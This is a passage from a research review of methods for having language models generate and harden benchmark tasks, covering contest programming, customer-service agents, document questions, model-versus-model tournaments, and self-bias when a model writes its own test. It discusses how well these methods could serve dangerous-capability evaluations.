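*BenchEvolver* mainly claims that its method doesn't need a model stronger than the ones on the panel. This matters because an evaluator who wants to test a successor has no stronger model to write the test. The claim holds up as an account of how the tasks were made. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Pro all wrote tasks that had to be too hard for panels that included them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote tasks but wasn't on the panels, because the team had left out Claude models for doing slightly worse on both sets of problems. In a further experiment, a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, was both generator and target, and it produced 586 harder problems from 404 seeds that it had solved five times out of five.

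The team then built a larger set for testing leading models, with 55 tasks that Gemini-3.1-Pro produced by making difficult seed tasks even harder. They ran eight models on it, and the table shows results for five of them.

| Model | Part in making the tasks | Pass rate on the seeds | Pass rate on the harder tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Generator and panel member | 96.5% | 56.8% |
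| GPT-5.4 | Panel member | 94.8% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 97.1% | 62.3% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | None | 74.4% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | None | 83.7% | 23.2% |

Gemini-3.1-Pro failed 43% of the time on tasks it had written itself. This can happen because it had more help writing the tasks than solving them. It wrote them starting from a working solution, could see the results of running its code, and got feedback over several rounds. When solving them, it had ten minutes to produce a finished program, so its failures show a limit only on what it can do in one short attempt.

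GPT-5.5 is the closest to a successor here. It is newer than GPT-5.4, did better on the seeds, and had no part in choosing the tasks. It still failed 38% of its attempts, which is the best evidence in these experiments that a test written by one model can be hard for a better one. If Opus was right that about 3% of Gemini-3.1-Pro's tasks are invalid, those tasks account for at most one in eleven of GPT-5.5's failures. But the team ran GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort, so its 62% success rate may be well below its best.

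The result is also less impressive for tasks written by a weaker model. Gemini-3-Flash hardened 35 tasks from medium-difficulty seeds. GPT-5.5 passed 80% of its attempts at these tasks, compared with 67% for Gemini-3-Flash. The easier seeds explain some of this, but evaluators should still expect a small model's tasks to be much less difficult for a large, newer model.

Qwen-3.7-Max scored lowest of the eight models on the difficult seeds but second highest on the harder versions, possibly because the system had kept tasks that the panel models GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro failed, which lowers those two models' scores in particular. That can't be the only reason, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro was not on the panel either, yet its score fell the most. With only 55 tasks, some of the change in ranking is probably chance. Still, a low pass rate on the panel is an uncertain guide to how a model from another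 company will do.

The claim is less convincing as an explanation of how anyone knows the tasks are sound. The validity figures come from Opus 4.7, which is more capable than the smaller generators. For the larger set, people reviewed every problem for correctness and quality. Of 90 evolved problems, 64 met the final standards, though some of the others failed only because they were too easy or because almost no model solved them. The experiment shows that a model can write tasks it can't reliably solve, but not that the same model could have confirmed they were sound without help.

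### Longer jobs and difficult customers

Contest problems usually depend on one clever idea, whereas much ordinary work consists of doing many simple things in the right order. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) made a test of such work harder. In this test, τ²-Bench, an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline, a shop or a phone company, and another model plays the customer. The agent has tools for jobs such as finding a booking or issuing a refund, and it passes if the company's database ends up in the right state.

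Human authors of such tests normally think of a story and then work out which tools it needs. Keren and colleagues started with the tools. They used a simple statistical model that picks each tool on the basis of the previous two. Leaving out some adjustments, the rule is

P(next tool) ∝ S⁺ / S⁻

where S⁺ measures how often the tool followed those two in sequences that Gemini-3-Flash judged plausible, and S⁻ measures the same for implausible sequences. Changing a reservation just after cancelling it appears mostly in implausible sequences, so the rule rarely picks it. On the airline tools, 87% of the sequences from the trained model were plausible, compared with 7% when tools were picked at random.

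The team sampled 2,000 sequences for each company, grouped similar ones and took one from each group, which gave 278 in all. Gemini-3-Flash turned each sequence into a clear, polite request with matching database records. Gemini-3-Pro then made the customer difficult.

In one airline task, a polite customer gives two booking numbers, asks for a flight change and some extra bags, and requests $50 for a delay. In the harder version, he won't give his booking numbers, insists on paying with a card that isn't in his profile, claims a higher membership level than he has, and demands $150. The ten correct tool calls are the same in both versions. Other tasks add decoys to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no seats left.

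The new tasks are harder partly because they are longer and partly because they contain distractions. The average airline task went from about three tool calls in the original test to eleven in the new one, and agents did roughly 30% worse on the longer half of the new tasks than on the shorter half. The difficult customers and decoys separately lowered success compared with the polite versions of the same tasks, by 36% to 55% when Gemini hardened the tasks and by 16% to 37% when GPT-5.2 did.

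Gemini-3-Flash's success rate on single attempts fell from 0.82–0.94 on the original test to 0.44–0.61 on the new one. This is a large drop, but the paper's headline result overstates it by giving the new range as 0.28–0.61. The 0.28 comes from a stricter measure, which requires an agent to succeed in all three of its attempts.

Other models lost much less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3-Flash had both scored 0.72 on the original airline tasks with the same simulated customer. On the new tasks, Claude scored 0.64 and Gemini only 0.34. Claude was the newest of the six models tested as agents and wasn't used to make the tasks, so its result suggests that this type of difficulty may not last long. The team used a later model, GPT-6 Luna, only to write tool sequences for comparison and didn't run it on the tasks.

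To check that a task was solvable, the team gave Gemini-3-Flash a shuffled list of the correct tool calls with some details missing, and kept the task if the model then succeeded. They tried this check on older tasks whose flaws were already known. In the airline set, it rejected all eight invalid tasks. In the retail set, 97% of the tasks it accepted were valid, but that figure depends on how few invalid tasks the set contained. Judging from the published rates, the check accepted about two of the nine invalid retail tasks. Across both sets, it accepted roughly 12% of invalid tasks and 80% of valid ones. If half of a generator's drafts were invalid, about 13% of those that passed a check with these rates would be invalid.

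The better evidence is that the researchers read all 15 tasks that no agent had solved and found every one valid. This is encouraging because any impossible tasks should be in that group, although the researchers were checking tasks they had made themselves. One likely reason for the good result is that the team hardened every task and tested whether it could be solved with hints, instead of producing many drafts and keeping the ones that models failed.

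The whole set cost $725 to generate, or about $2.60 per task, and running the agents on it cost another $520. By comparison, one hour of a specialist's time can cost over $300.

In an extension to AppWorld, where agents write code to operate phone-style apps, DeepSeek-3.1 scored higher on the hardened tasks than on the original tasks written by people. It completed 42% of a sample of the originals, 84% of the new tasks before hardening, and 54% after. The sample had only 24 original tasks and the team ran each model once, so the exact figures are unreliable. But they show why an evaluator should compare hardened tasks with the human-written test as well as with the generator's first drafts: a model can write tasks that are too easy, then harden them only to about the difficulty of the originals.

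### Keeping the answer and burying it

Kumaran and colleagues wanted to avoid wrong reference solutions altogether. Their method, HARDEN, changes only the material a solver reads and leaves the correct answer the same. They applied it to questions about company accounts, medical abstracts and confidentiality agreements.

A model first looks through the cases and lists ways to complicate them. For the company accounts, it suggested abbreviating the labels in tables, mixing number formats and adding irrelevant figures. Claude Opus 4.8 then writes 11 variants of a case in each of four rounds. Two checks throw out variants that have lost necessary evidence or look unrealistic. The target model answers each remaining variant ten times, and the variant with the lowest score becomes the starting point for the next round.

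In one case, the model must decide whether an agreement requires the recipient of confidential information to return or destroy some of it when the agreement ends. The correct answer is that the agreement doesn't mention this. Opus added several formal opening clauses and some addresses for notices, without changing the clauses that have legal effect. The largest target model's score then fell from ten correct answers out of ten to three. The revised task requires more reading, but no new legal knowledge or extra step of reasoning.

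Accuracy fell by 22.7 percentage points, from about 74% to 51%, averaged over the three subjects and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model. A single rewrite by Opus had almost no effect, and it made the models slightly more accurate on the medical questions. The added difficulty evidently comes from the search. Opus couldn't predict which changes would confuse a Qwen model, but the method could try dozens and keep the one that did.

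That also makes luck a problem. Suppose a model gets a question right 90% of the time, and none of the 44 variants is harder than the original. If the model answers each variant ten times, there is about a 96% chance that it scores 7 or lower on at least one, and a search that picks the lowest score would then report a drop of at least 20 points even though the variant is no harder. Evaluators using this method should therefore test the selected variants again with fresh answers before trusting their pass rates. Luck can't account for the largest drops, such as the middle-sized model's fall from 78% to 34% on the medical questions, but it might account for a fair part of the smaller ones.

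The same model that wrote the variants also checked them, with three votes on each question. Kumaran and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of people recruited online who said they worked in finance or health care. For 39 of the 40 variants, most participants said the answer was still correct, including 19 of the 20 that the model had rejected. Either the model was too strict or the participants missed real errors, and the study doesn't show which. In a second test, on 21 finance cases where two of the researchers had agreed on the right verdict, the model gave the same verdict 86% of the time. These results are weak evidence that the answers stay correct, which is meant to be the method's main advantage.

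The method worked about as well on the largest Qwen model as on the smallest. But the researchers ran a separate search against each model, so this doesn't show that a variant that makes a small model fail will also make a large one fail, which they say they have yet to measure. They also switched off the models' reasoning, and a model that can think before answering may be better at ignoring irrelevant clauses. Finally, Opus 4.8 was helping to find weaknesses in less capable models, whereas an evaluator preparing for a successor has to find weaknesses in a more capable one.

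Selecting questions because they are hard for one model tends to find that model's quirks. *ARENABENCHER* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) instead selected questions using three models at a time, drawn from a pool of six small open ones. GPT-4o rewrote each question, and the system kept the rewrites that most lowered the three models' average performance. On school mathematics problems, the best model in the pool fell from 90% to 59%. When the system used one model at a time, the best model's score fell only to 64%.

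GPT-4o also checked its own rewrites, but this time three annotators with mathematical training then checked 100 of them. They found that 96 were correct and 95 still tested the original skill. One failure that Liu and colleagues published has both faults. The rewritten question omits a time that the solver needs, and it adds a division that the original didn't require. They tested only models from the pool that helped select the questions, so there is no result for a model outside it.

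### Setting difficulty with dials

Dsouza and colleagues used an ordinary program to write their puzzles, which involve pieces moving on a board. The model only adjusted settings such as the board size and the number of moves.

The user names a pass rate, such as 25%. A designer model proposes settings, the program generates a small batch of puzzles, and the target model attempts them. The designer then sees the settings and the resulting pass rate, and tries again. After ten rounds, the system keeps the settings with the smallest gap

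g = |measured pass rate − requested pass rate|

and uses them to generate the full test.

Feedback accounts for most of the designer model's accuracy. When GPT-5 chose settings for the board puzzles without any feedback, it missed the requested pass rate by 45 percentage points on average, which was worse than choosing at random. With ten rounds of feedback, it missed by about 5 points. The team ran each experiment only three times and the error margins are wide, but a gain of that size is unlikely to be chance. Designer models evidently struggle to predict how hard a task will be for another model, but correct their predictions fairly well once they see results.

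No person checked the individual puzzles. The team assumed the answers were right because a program had calculated them, which is reasonable for pieces on a board. The added difficulty comes mostly from having more steps and more to keep track of. This is also true of the team's airline tasks, where the adjustable settings include the number of passengers, bags and actions. The method is limited because somebody has to build the program first, and it can only produce the types of task that person thought of.

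The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent the dials for the airline tasks. It proposed sensible ones, such as how cooperative the customer is, and people built the feasible ones. These worked well for medium and hard tests, with gaps as small as one or two points. For easy tests the gap reached 24 points, compared with 16 for human-designed dials. This weakness may not matter much to evaluators of dangerous capabilities, who care mainly about hard tests.

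All of these tests were tuned on o4-mini. Dsouza and colleagues also ran them on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the pass rates on the airline tasks were similar. They didn't run them on GPT-5 or the other designer models, which would have been an easy way to check whether the tests stay hard for a better model. The method can't target a successor's pass rate before the successor exists, but it could be quick to readjust once it does, since ten rounds of small batches take far less work than writing a new test.

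### Which kinds of difficulty matter

The table roughly classifies where the added difficulty comes from. Its last column covers only models that were newer than the generators and had no part in making or selecting the tasks.

| Work | Main source of difficulty | Newer outside model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *BenchEvolver* | Deeper skill, with some extra steps | GPT-5.5 failed 20% to 38% of attempts |
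| Keren and colleagues | More steps and more distraction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 11% to 19% of its original score |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Distraction | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Mixed, including extra steps | None |
| Dsouza and colleagues | More steps | None |

Expert review, as well as pass rates, suggests that the evolved problems in the first row require deeper skill. Six programming-contest experts reviewed 207 of these problems alongside their seeds, without knowing which were which. Their median difficulty estimate, on the rating scale of the contest site Codeforces, was 1125 for the seeds and 2100 for the evolved problems, roughly the difference between a problem for a novice and one for a strong competitor. In 96% of the families they reviewed, the new versions required at least one type of algorithm that the seed didn't. The experts also found the new problems slightly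 clearer than the seeds, so confusing wording doesn't explain the added difficulty. But all the algorithms they listed were established ones, so the generator was combining known techniques. That may make problems too hard for today's models, but not for a model that can apply the same techniques with fewer mistakes.

Distraction is the least useful kind of difficulty for most tests of dangerous capabilities. A criminal who asks a model for help wants it to succeed. He can cut the irrelevant clauses out of a document, and he has no reason to withhold information or lie, as customers in the airline tasks do about their booking numbers and membership. A model that fails because the user was unhelpful might do very well with a cooperative one. The exception is distraction created by the target. A company may fill its network with decoy accounts to slow intruders down, and an attacker can't ask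 for their removal. A hacking exercise would therefore benefit from decoy records like those in the airline tasks, but not from uncooperative users.

Adding steps is easier to defend, as long as the dangerous act really has that many. Requiring deeper skill can change what the task tests. In one SciCode seed, the task is to compute a standard measure of how strongly the parts of a quantum system are linked. The harder version requires a different measure, taken over every pair of parts. A model could excel at the original task and still fail the harder one because it doesn't know the new formula.

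Drift of this sort does little harm in a general programming test, but it could be serious in a dangerous-capability evaluation, where a model's failure is reassuring only if the exercise is no harder than the act it stands for. All five teams judged difficulty by how well models did, and none checked whether the result was still easier than some real-world act. Suppose an evaluator starts with an exercise that any competent intruder could do and hardens it until the best model fails. The final version may need a technique that real intruders never use, so a model that fails it could still break into a real network. To rule this out, an expert on intrusions would have to judge, for each change, whether a real attacker would face the same obstacle.

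## Experiments in which models set tasks for each other

Hardening requires an existing task. A model can instead write new tasks, guided by another model's mistakes, as in Henniger and Poesia's puzzle tournament. This appeals to evaluators because the tasks should get harder as the models improve. But scores may not be comparable from one year to the next if the test keeps changing, and a contest between models doesn't ensure that the tasks test a particular dangerous capability.

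### A tournament of Python puzzles

Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, ran a game of 50 rounds. In each round, every model set one question, and all the models answered it, including the one that set it. The task was always to work out what a short Python program prints. One program from the experiments adds up the positions, counting from 0, of the letters in "hello" whose standard character codes are above 108. Only the "o", at position 4, qualifies, so the program prints 4.

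The researchers find the right answer by running the program, so they don't have to trust a model's judgement. The setter also writes nine wrong answers. A solver sees the right answer and three of the wrong ones in random order, and tries again with new selections until its success rate is precise enough. The standard error of that rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *N* is the number of tries. The tries stop once this falls below 0.05, which takes about 100 tries for a model that is right half the time and about 36 for one that is right 90% of the time. The repetition is worthwhile because Claude Sonnet 3.5's success on a question varied a lot with the choice and order of the options.

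A setter has three chances per round to produce a program that runs without errors and differs enough from its own earlier ones. The second condition stops a model from asking about the same weakness in its rivals 50 times.

The instructions offered each model a point for every valid question it set and a point for every correct answer, including answers to its own questions. A model earned nothing when a rival failed its question, but the rival missed a point. The best strategy, which the instructions also stated, was therefore to set questions that the model could answer and its rivals couldn't. These points were only an incentive. To rank the models, the researchers compared each pair on every question. The model with the higher success rate won, and a difference below 0.05 counted as a draw. TrueSkill, a rating system designed for competitive games, then converted the wins and draws into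 ratings.

Claude Sonnet 4 had a rating of 30.7, far ahead of the other five models. Sonnet 3.5 had 25.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash 24.7 and GPT-4o 24.1, while Claude Haiku 3 and Haiku 3.5 had just under 22. This ranking was close to the models' ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (rank correlation 0.92), but much less close to their ranking on BigBench Hard (0.30). Both correlations are imprecise because there were only six models.

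### Weaker setters and stronger solvers

In the experiment most relevant to evaluators, Gould and colleagues first ran the game with four of the six models, leaving out Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4. They then gave the two Sonnets the questions from that game. The questions clearly separated the Sonnets, and the ranking hardly changed when both later joined the game and set questions of their own. Questions written by weaker models could therefore reliably distinguish two stronger ones, at least on this type of task.

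They could do so because a setter doesn't need to know the answer to its own question. Writing a confusing program is easier than working out by hand what it prints, and running it to get the answer takes no skill. Haiku 3.5 couldn't answer any of its own questions more than 55% of the time, but they still counted.

Ranking two models is easier than finding the limits of what they can do, though, and the game could have ranked these two correctly even if Sonnet 4 had answered every question correctly. The method also depends on the solver not being able to run code. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that a model with that ability would solve these puzzles trivially. They say the same game could use other tasks that a program can check, such as proving theorems in a formal language or writing code that passes a set of tests. They haven't tried these, and an evaluator who has to give the target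 model an attacker's tools would need tasks like them.

### Newcomers that raise the difficulty

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest in mathematics, without multiple choice. Each of the 19 entrants wrote 30 problems, made them harder, and attempted all the other entrants' problems. Some entrants were the same model at two levels of reasoning effort.

Of the problems written by the two newest models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, 27.6% were too hard for at least one of the three best older solvers, compared with 8.0% of the problems by other entrants. This is good evidence that the contest gets harder when stronger models join. But an evaluator needs older models to write problems that are hard for newer ones, and these figures don't measure that. Of all the valid problems, 39% were solved by every model that tried them, even though the models that wrote them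 had been trying to make them difficult.

The contest weakens the premise that a model can write only problems it can solve. The rank correlation between solving and writing, calculated from the published ratings, is about 0.6, compared with 0.81 in Henniger and Poesia's tournament. Gemini-3-Flash at low effort ranked last as a solver but eighth as a writer. Part of the reason may be that the hardest problems weren't the most advanced. GPT-5.2 wrote a problem in algebraic topology that 17 of 19 models solved, and a two-sentence problem about colouring a 12-sided figure that only 11 solved. A model that recognises the topology can apply a standard method, whereas the colouring problem doesn't indicate which method to use.

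Whenever a solver disagreed with the writer's answer, GPT-5.4 decided whether the problem was sound and which answer was right. It excluded 11 of the 570 problems. Gemini-3.1-Pro repeated the check on 414 problems and agreed on 97.5% of the decisions to keep or exclude. The two models chose different answers to two problems, and when Xu and colleagues worked these out by hand, they found that each model had been wrong once. The comparison exposed few errors, but it can't detect mistakes that both models make.

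Unlike the Python puzzles, these problems stayed difficult when solvers could run code. In a separate experiment with the four strongest writers, the solvers' error rate on the hardened problems fell only from 25.0% to 21.1%.

### Searching one model for weak spots

A generator can also study a single target instead of competing with it. *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Adaptive Evaluations, in which the target first answers an ordinary set of questions. An "evaluator agent" then reads a sample of the target's right and wrong answers, often with its reasoning, and proposes a theory about the target's weaknesses. One theory might be that GPT-4o-mini misreads contract clauses with several exceptions. The agent writes a new question to test the theory, then revises the theory based on the target's answer.

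The agent wrote harder questions when it knew the target model's record. On questions about merger agreements, knowing which answers had been wrong made its questions much harder, and reading the target's reasoning made them harder still. The reasoning made no difference on questions about common misconceptions.

A judge model rejects 40% to 70% of drafts as incorrect, too easy or off the subject, and a similarity check removes many more, so most are discarded. To test the judge, Brown and colleagues asked 20 people about 20 questions on misconceptions. The majority agreed with the judge on every question, although individual raters agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Flawed questions can still get through, such as a published one about the shape of a falling raindrop whose options include "like a hamburger bun" and "different shapes". Both answers are defensible, because large drops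 flatten into a bun shape while small ones stay nearly round.

The forecasting tests avoid the need for an answer key. If a model gives event A a 50% chance, and gives B a 40% chance if A happens, it should give both together a 20% chance. Suppose it says 35% instead. Apart from a small constant, the researchers' measure of inconsistency is

v = |ab − c| / √(ab(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) + c(1 − c))

where *a* is the chance of A, *b* the chance of B given A, and *c* the chance of both. In this example it comes to about 0.26, and a consistent forecaster would score 0. With Llama 3.1 70B as the evaluator agent, models were about twice as inconsistent as on the original questions. They included GPT-4o, generally a stronger model than Llama.

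Checking forecasts for inconsistency is a promising way for a weaker model to catch a stronger one's mistakes, because the weaker model can prove that a mistake exists without knowing the right forecast. A stronger question-writer still did much better. GPT-4o's average score was 0.33 on questions written by Llama and 0.62 on those written by DeepSeek-R1. But inconsistency is weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, because a model can give incoherent probabilities and still be good at breaking into networks.

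Questions aimed at a strong model were usually hard for weaker models too. The exception was in forecasting, where questions aimed at o1-mini were unusually easy for other models, perhaps because it was a poor forecaster despite good results elsewhere. As in the mathematics contest, evaluators would instead need questions to stay hard for a stronger model. The researchers also caution that their question sets were noisy and small, with 40 questions in a typical run.

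### Test construction as an optimisation problem

In *AutoBencher*, the person building the test states what a good one looks like, and a model searches for topics that fit. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, define three quantities to maximise:

- Difficulty is the error rate of the best model.
- Separability is the average distance of the models' scores from their mean.
- Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual scores and the scores one would predict from older tests.

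If three models score 90%, 70% and 50%, difficulty is 0.10 and separability is 0.13. The search maximises

J = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

among topics that pass a test of importance. For history, economics and science, the test was that the topic's Wikipedia article had at least 500,000 views.

GPT-4 Turbo proposes five topics, writes 50 questions on each, and receives a target model's results. It uses those results to propose better topics. After eight rounds, the system picks the topic with the highest J. A run costs about $15.

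Li and colleagues accept the circularity objection for a generator that has no advantage over the target, so they let the generator read the relevant Wikipedia article while the target answers from memory. In mathematics, the generator can compute the answer with a Python library. In economics, the best model got 32% of the questions wrong when GPT-4 Turbo wrote them with access to the articles, and none wrong when it wrote them without access.

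The advantage lasts only as long as the target lacks the same information. Someone planning an attack can read Wikipedia, so an evaluator would have to use something an attacker couldn't easily get, such as an unpublished report of a software flaw. Li and colleagues also suggest giving the generator more computing time, or using tasks that are easier to create than to solve. For example, it is easier to come across a fact while browsing than to find it on purpose.

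The search found failures that few people would have thought to look for. Gemini Pro usually ranked about sixth of 17 models on economics but came 16th on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, rose from eighth to second on the same topic.

Such a result could come from something odd in GPT-4 Turbo's questions rather than a gap in knowledge. To check, the researchers asked crowd workers to write questions on the same topics. The rankings were again unusual, which suggests that the gaps are real. But the best model's error rate in economics was only 13% on the human questions, against 32% on the generated ones, so more than half of the difficulty seems to have come from how GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions.

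Wrong answer keys explain a little of that. People who checked the questions found errors in about 5% of them overall and in 6.7% of the science questions. The best model got 47.5% of the science questions wrong, so bad keys could account for up to a seventh of its failures there. The researchers report 22% more model errors than on human-written tests and say the improvement holds in every domain. Their table contradicts this for the multilingual questions, where it lists a difficulty of 0.11 for the generated set and 0.61 for the human-written one.

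### Tasks that evolve along with the models

Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) changed the models as well as the tasks in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*. They wanted to produce a varied group of small models, so they used the tasks to select models rather than as a test for its own sake.

The system keeps 16 models and up to 250 tasks. In each generation it makes eight new models by blending the weights of existing ones, sometimes with random changes, and keeps those that solve many tasks or solve tasks that better models fail. Every five generations, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites some of the tasks. It writes a harder version of a task if more than half of the current models pass it, and an easier version if fewer than half do. It can also write a new variant. The larger model then tries to solve its own task and corrects any faults it finds in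 the grader. If none of the current models can solve the new task, the system discards it and restores the old one.

Three reviewers judged 97.8% of a sample of 47 rewritten tasks to be correct and 69% to be different in kind from standard test questions.

In one experiment, Dai and colleagues allowed only harder versions of tasks and new variants. Harder versions dominated for most of the run but became less common from generation 35. By generation 45, only 23 of the 71 new tasks were harder versions. They take this to mean that the models had reached the limit of their abilities. This makes sense, because task difficulty was following the models' abilities closely, and models that fail more tasks leave fewer that need to be made harder.

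This filtering is good for developing models, but it is a problem for an evaluator who wants an upper bound. Like HARDEN's rule against questions that the model never passes, it removes sound tasks that are too hard for current models along with the impossible ones. An evaluator could use the method but keep the unsolved tasks in a separate set for experts to check.

### Losing the fixed scale

A contest between models has no outside unit of difficulty, so models of different ability can get the same score. If last year's best model passed half of last year's tasks and this year's best model passes half of a new, harder set, their scores are identical even though the second model is more capable. A time horizon avoids this problem because it measures tasks in hours of human work, which don't change when a new model arrives.

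Xu and colleagues use a formula from school testing, the Rasch model, to put solvers and problems on one scale. The chance that a solver of ability *s* solves a problem of difficulty *d* is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

The formula depends only on the difference between *s* and *d*, so adding five points to the rating of every solver and every problem would not change its predictions. The researchers therefore fix Grok 4.1 Fast's rating at 1500 and measure the others relative to it. GPT-5.4's rating as a solver is 2268, so its odds of solving any given problem are about 83 times Grok's.

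This works while the reference model still solves some of the problems. Once it fails nearly all of them, the results no longer show how far behind it is. The comparison then has to go through a series of intermediate models, and each step adds some error. The formula also assumes that all the problems measure a single ability, which becomes less plausible if new models write new kinds of problem.

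Gould and colleagues report that their ranking stayed stable whether they added Sonnet 3.5 before Sonnet 4 or after it. They conclude that the game can track progress without constant recalibration. But a stable ranking doesn't provide a fixed scale for measuring ability. If every model became much better at hacking at the same time, the ranking could stay the same while the danger from all of them increased.

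A better remedy is to keep the old tasks and run both generations of models on the old and new sets. Dai and colleagues do part of this by storing every accepted task and testing models from different generations on the whole archive. But they relied on fixed, human-written tests such as MMLU to show that their models were improving. Once a successor passes everything in the archive, the evaluator also has to measure how badly the old model does on the new tasks.

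### Losing the link to a threat

Competition rewards a generator for any failure it can cause. In the Python game, the models could ask about anything a program can compute, and they mostly asked about programming and algorithm tricks. A rival that misreads an obscure rule of Python concedes a point, but its mistake is almost no evidence of whether it could help someone culture a pathogen. Selecting tasks against several models at once, as Liu and colleagues did, makes a failure less likely to be one model's quirk, but it doesn't make the failure more relevant to dangerous capabilities.

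*AutoBencher* and *Adaptive Evaluations* included tests on harmful subjects, such as cryptocurrency scams and harassment. However, those tests mainly measured whether a model would refuse a request, not whether it could carry out something dangerous.

The same freedom can also leave gaps in what the questions cover. Gould and colleagues point out that every model in a game might share a blind spot, so that no setter would test for it. Their rule against repetition keeps a model's questions different from one another, but it can't guarantee that the questions cover the whole subject. The researchers suggest starting the setters off with questions from a wider range of models and tasks.

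For dangerous capabilities, *AutoBencher*'s test of importance offers a more direct way to restore the link. An evaluator could replace the count of Wikipedia views with a list of the steps that a particular attack requires, and let the model search only within that list. Specialists would have to write the list and check that the resulting tasks were no harder than the steps they represent. Li and colleagues likewise say that people need to check generated questions for correctness and importance, even though this slows the work, and that automatic tests should complement human-written ones rather than replace them.

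## Experiments on whether a test favours the model that wrote it

In a contest where every model writes questions for all the models to answer, the scores can also show whether a model does unusually well on its own questions. This matters because a developer may well use its latest model to write the tests for its next one. If a test favours the model that wrote it, and perhaps related models, the scores depend partly on which model the evaluator chose as the writer.

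In the usual experiment, several models each write a test on the same subject. Every model then takes every test, and often a test written by people as well. The table gives invented scores, in percent, for three models.

| Test written by | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60 | 66 | 54 | 60 |
| Model A | 77 | 70 | 63 | 70 |
| Model B | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
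| Model C | 49 | 54 | 47 | 50 |

Raw scores are misleading here. Model A gets 77% on its own test and only 50% and 49% on the tests by B and C, but much of that gap exists because A's test is easy for everyone. Model B does worse on its own test than on A's, which looks like the opposite of favouritism, but B's test is simply harder. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore divide each score by the average score of a set of reference models on the same test:

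r(M, T) = score of M on test T / average score of the reference models on test T

self-bias(M) = r(M, test written by M) − r(M, test written by people)

A's bias is 77/70 − 60/60, or 0.10. B's is 60/50 − 66/60, also 0.10, and C's is 0.04. Only A's bias reverses a ranking. A beats B on its own test but loses to B on the other three. B's bias is just as large but changes no ranking, because B would have come first anyway.

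Yuan and colleagues had seven models write tests and found an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, a bias of 0.103 amounts to about six percentage points. That could change the ranking of models with similar scores, but it would not make a weak model look like a strong one.

The values for individual models are less reliable than the averages. Some models did relatively badly on nearly all the machine-written tests, and a statistical check suggested that they had seen the human-written questions in training. That would inflate their scores on the human test and so lower their measured self-bias. The averages are largely unaffected because the seven models were also the reference models. Their relative scores on any one test must average 1, so one model's inflated score is offset by lower relative scores for the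 others.

### Mostly a matter of wrong answers

Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time to find out where the bias comes from. They tested the effect of style by having the model reword human-written questions while keeping the human answers. To test the effect of topic, they had OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for human annotators, reword and answer the model's own questions. To test the effect of wrong answers, they kept the human questions and replaced the answer key with the model's own answers.

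Wrong answers had the largest effect, making up 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. Topic and style each contributed between 9% and 18%. These shares are approximate because the effects overlap. In mathematics, the three effects add up to 0.137, more than the total bias of 0.103.

The mechanism is simple. A model that thinks 17 times 6 is 112 puts 112 in the answer key, says 112 again when it takes the test, and gets a mark. A rival that correctly says 102 loses one. Yuan and colleagues prove that, on average, models score at least as well when each is marked against its own key as when keys and models are paired at random. With *T* models, and with pᵢ(y) as the chance that model *i* gives answer *y*, the difference on a question is

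E₁ − E₂ = (1 / 2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

which can't be negative. Suppose one model says 112 with probability 0.9 and 102 otherwise, while another says 112 with probability 0.2 and 102 otherwise. Marked against their own keys, they average 75%. Over all four pairings of model and key, the average is 50.5%. The right answer doesn't appear in the calculation at all.

If this explanation is correct, self-bias should be small when the correct answer doesn't depend on the writer's opinion, and several studies fit this. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tests models on invented patient records. The answers come from structured data about each patient, and a language model writes only the clinical notes. When GPT 5.3 replaced Kimi 2.5 as the writer of the notes for 100 patients, the models' ranking hardly changed, and GPT did worse on its own version. *DevBench* (2026), a set of code-completion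 tasks written by three models from different companies, found no significant advantage for models from the writer's company.

Programming problems are the closest of these to hacking tasks. In *UniCode*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini write problems and determined the correct outputs mainly by comparing the results of several independent solutions. As a check, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 104 more problems. O4-mini passed 66.9% of its own problems and 70.2% of DeepSeek-R1's. DeepSeek-R1 scored five percentage points higher on its own problems than on o4-mini's, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance in a set of 104.

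*UniCode* also shows why measuring self-bias requires comparison tests written by other models as well as by people. Four of the models have scores on both generated sets and on LiveCodeBench, which people wrote. For those four, Yuan and colleagues' formula gives o4-mini a self-bias of about 0.08, but the same calculation gives it an advantage of about 0.13 on the test that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. O4-mini seems to do relatively well on this kind of machine-written problem, whichever model wrote it.

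Fixed answers don't always prevent a test from favouring the model that wrote it. *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how models respond to conflicts between social roles, found no self-preference when it used a different model to generate the test. *RankJudge* (2026), which has models judge pairs of conversations, found an advantage for whichever model had written the conversations, but the other models' rankings barely changed.

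### Pooling the writers

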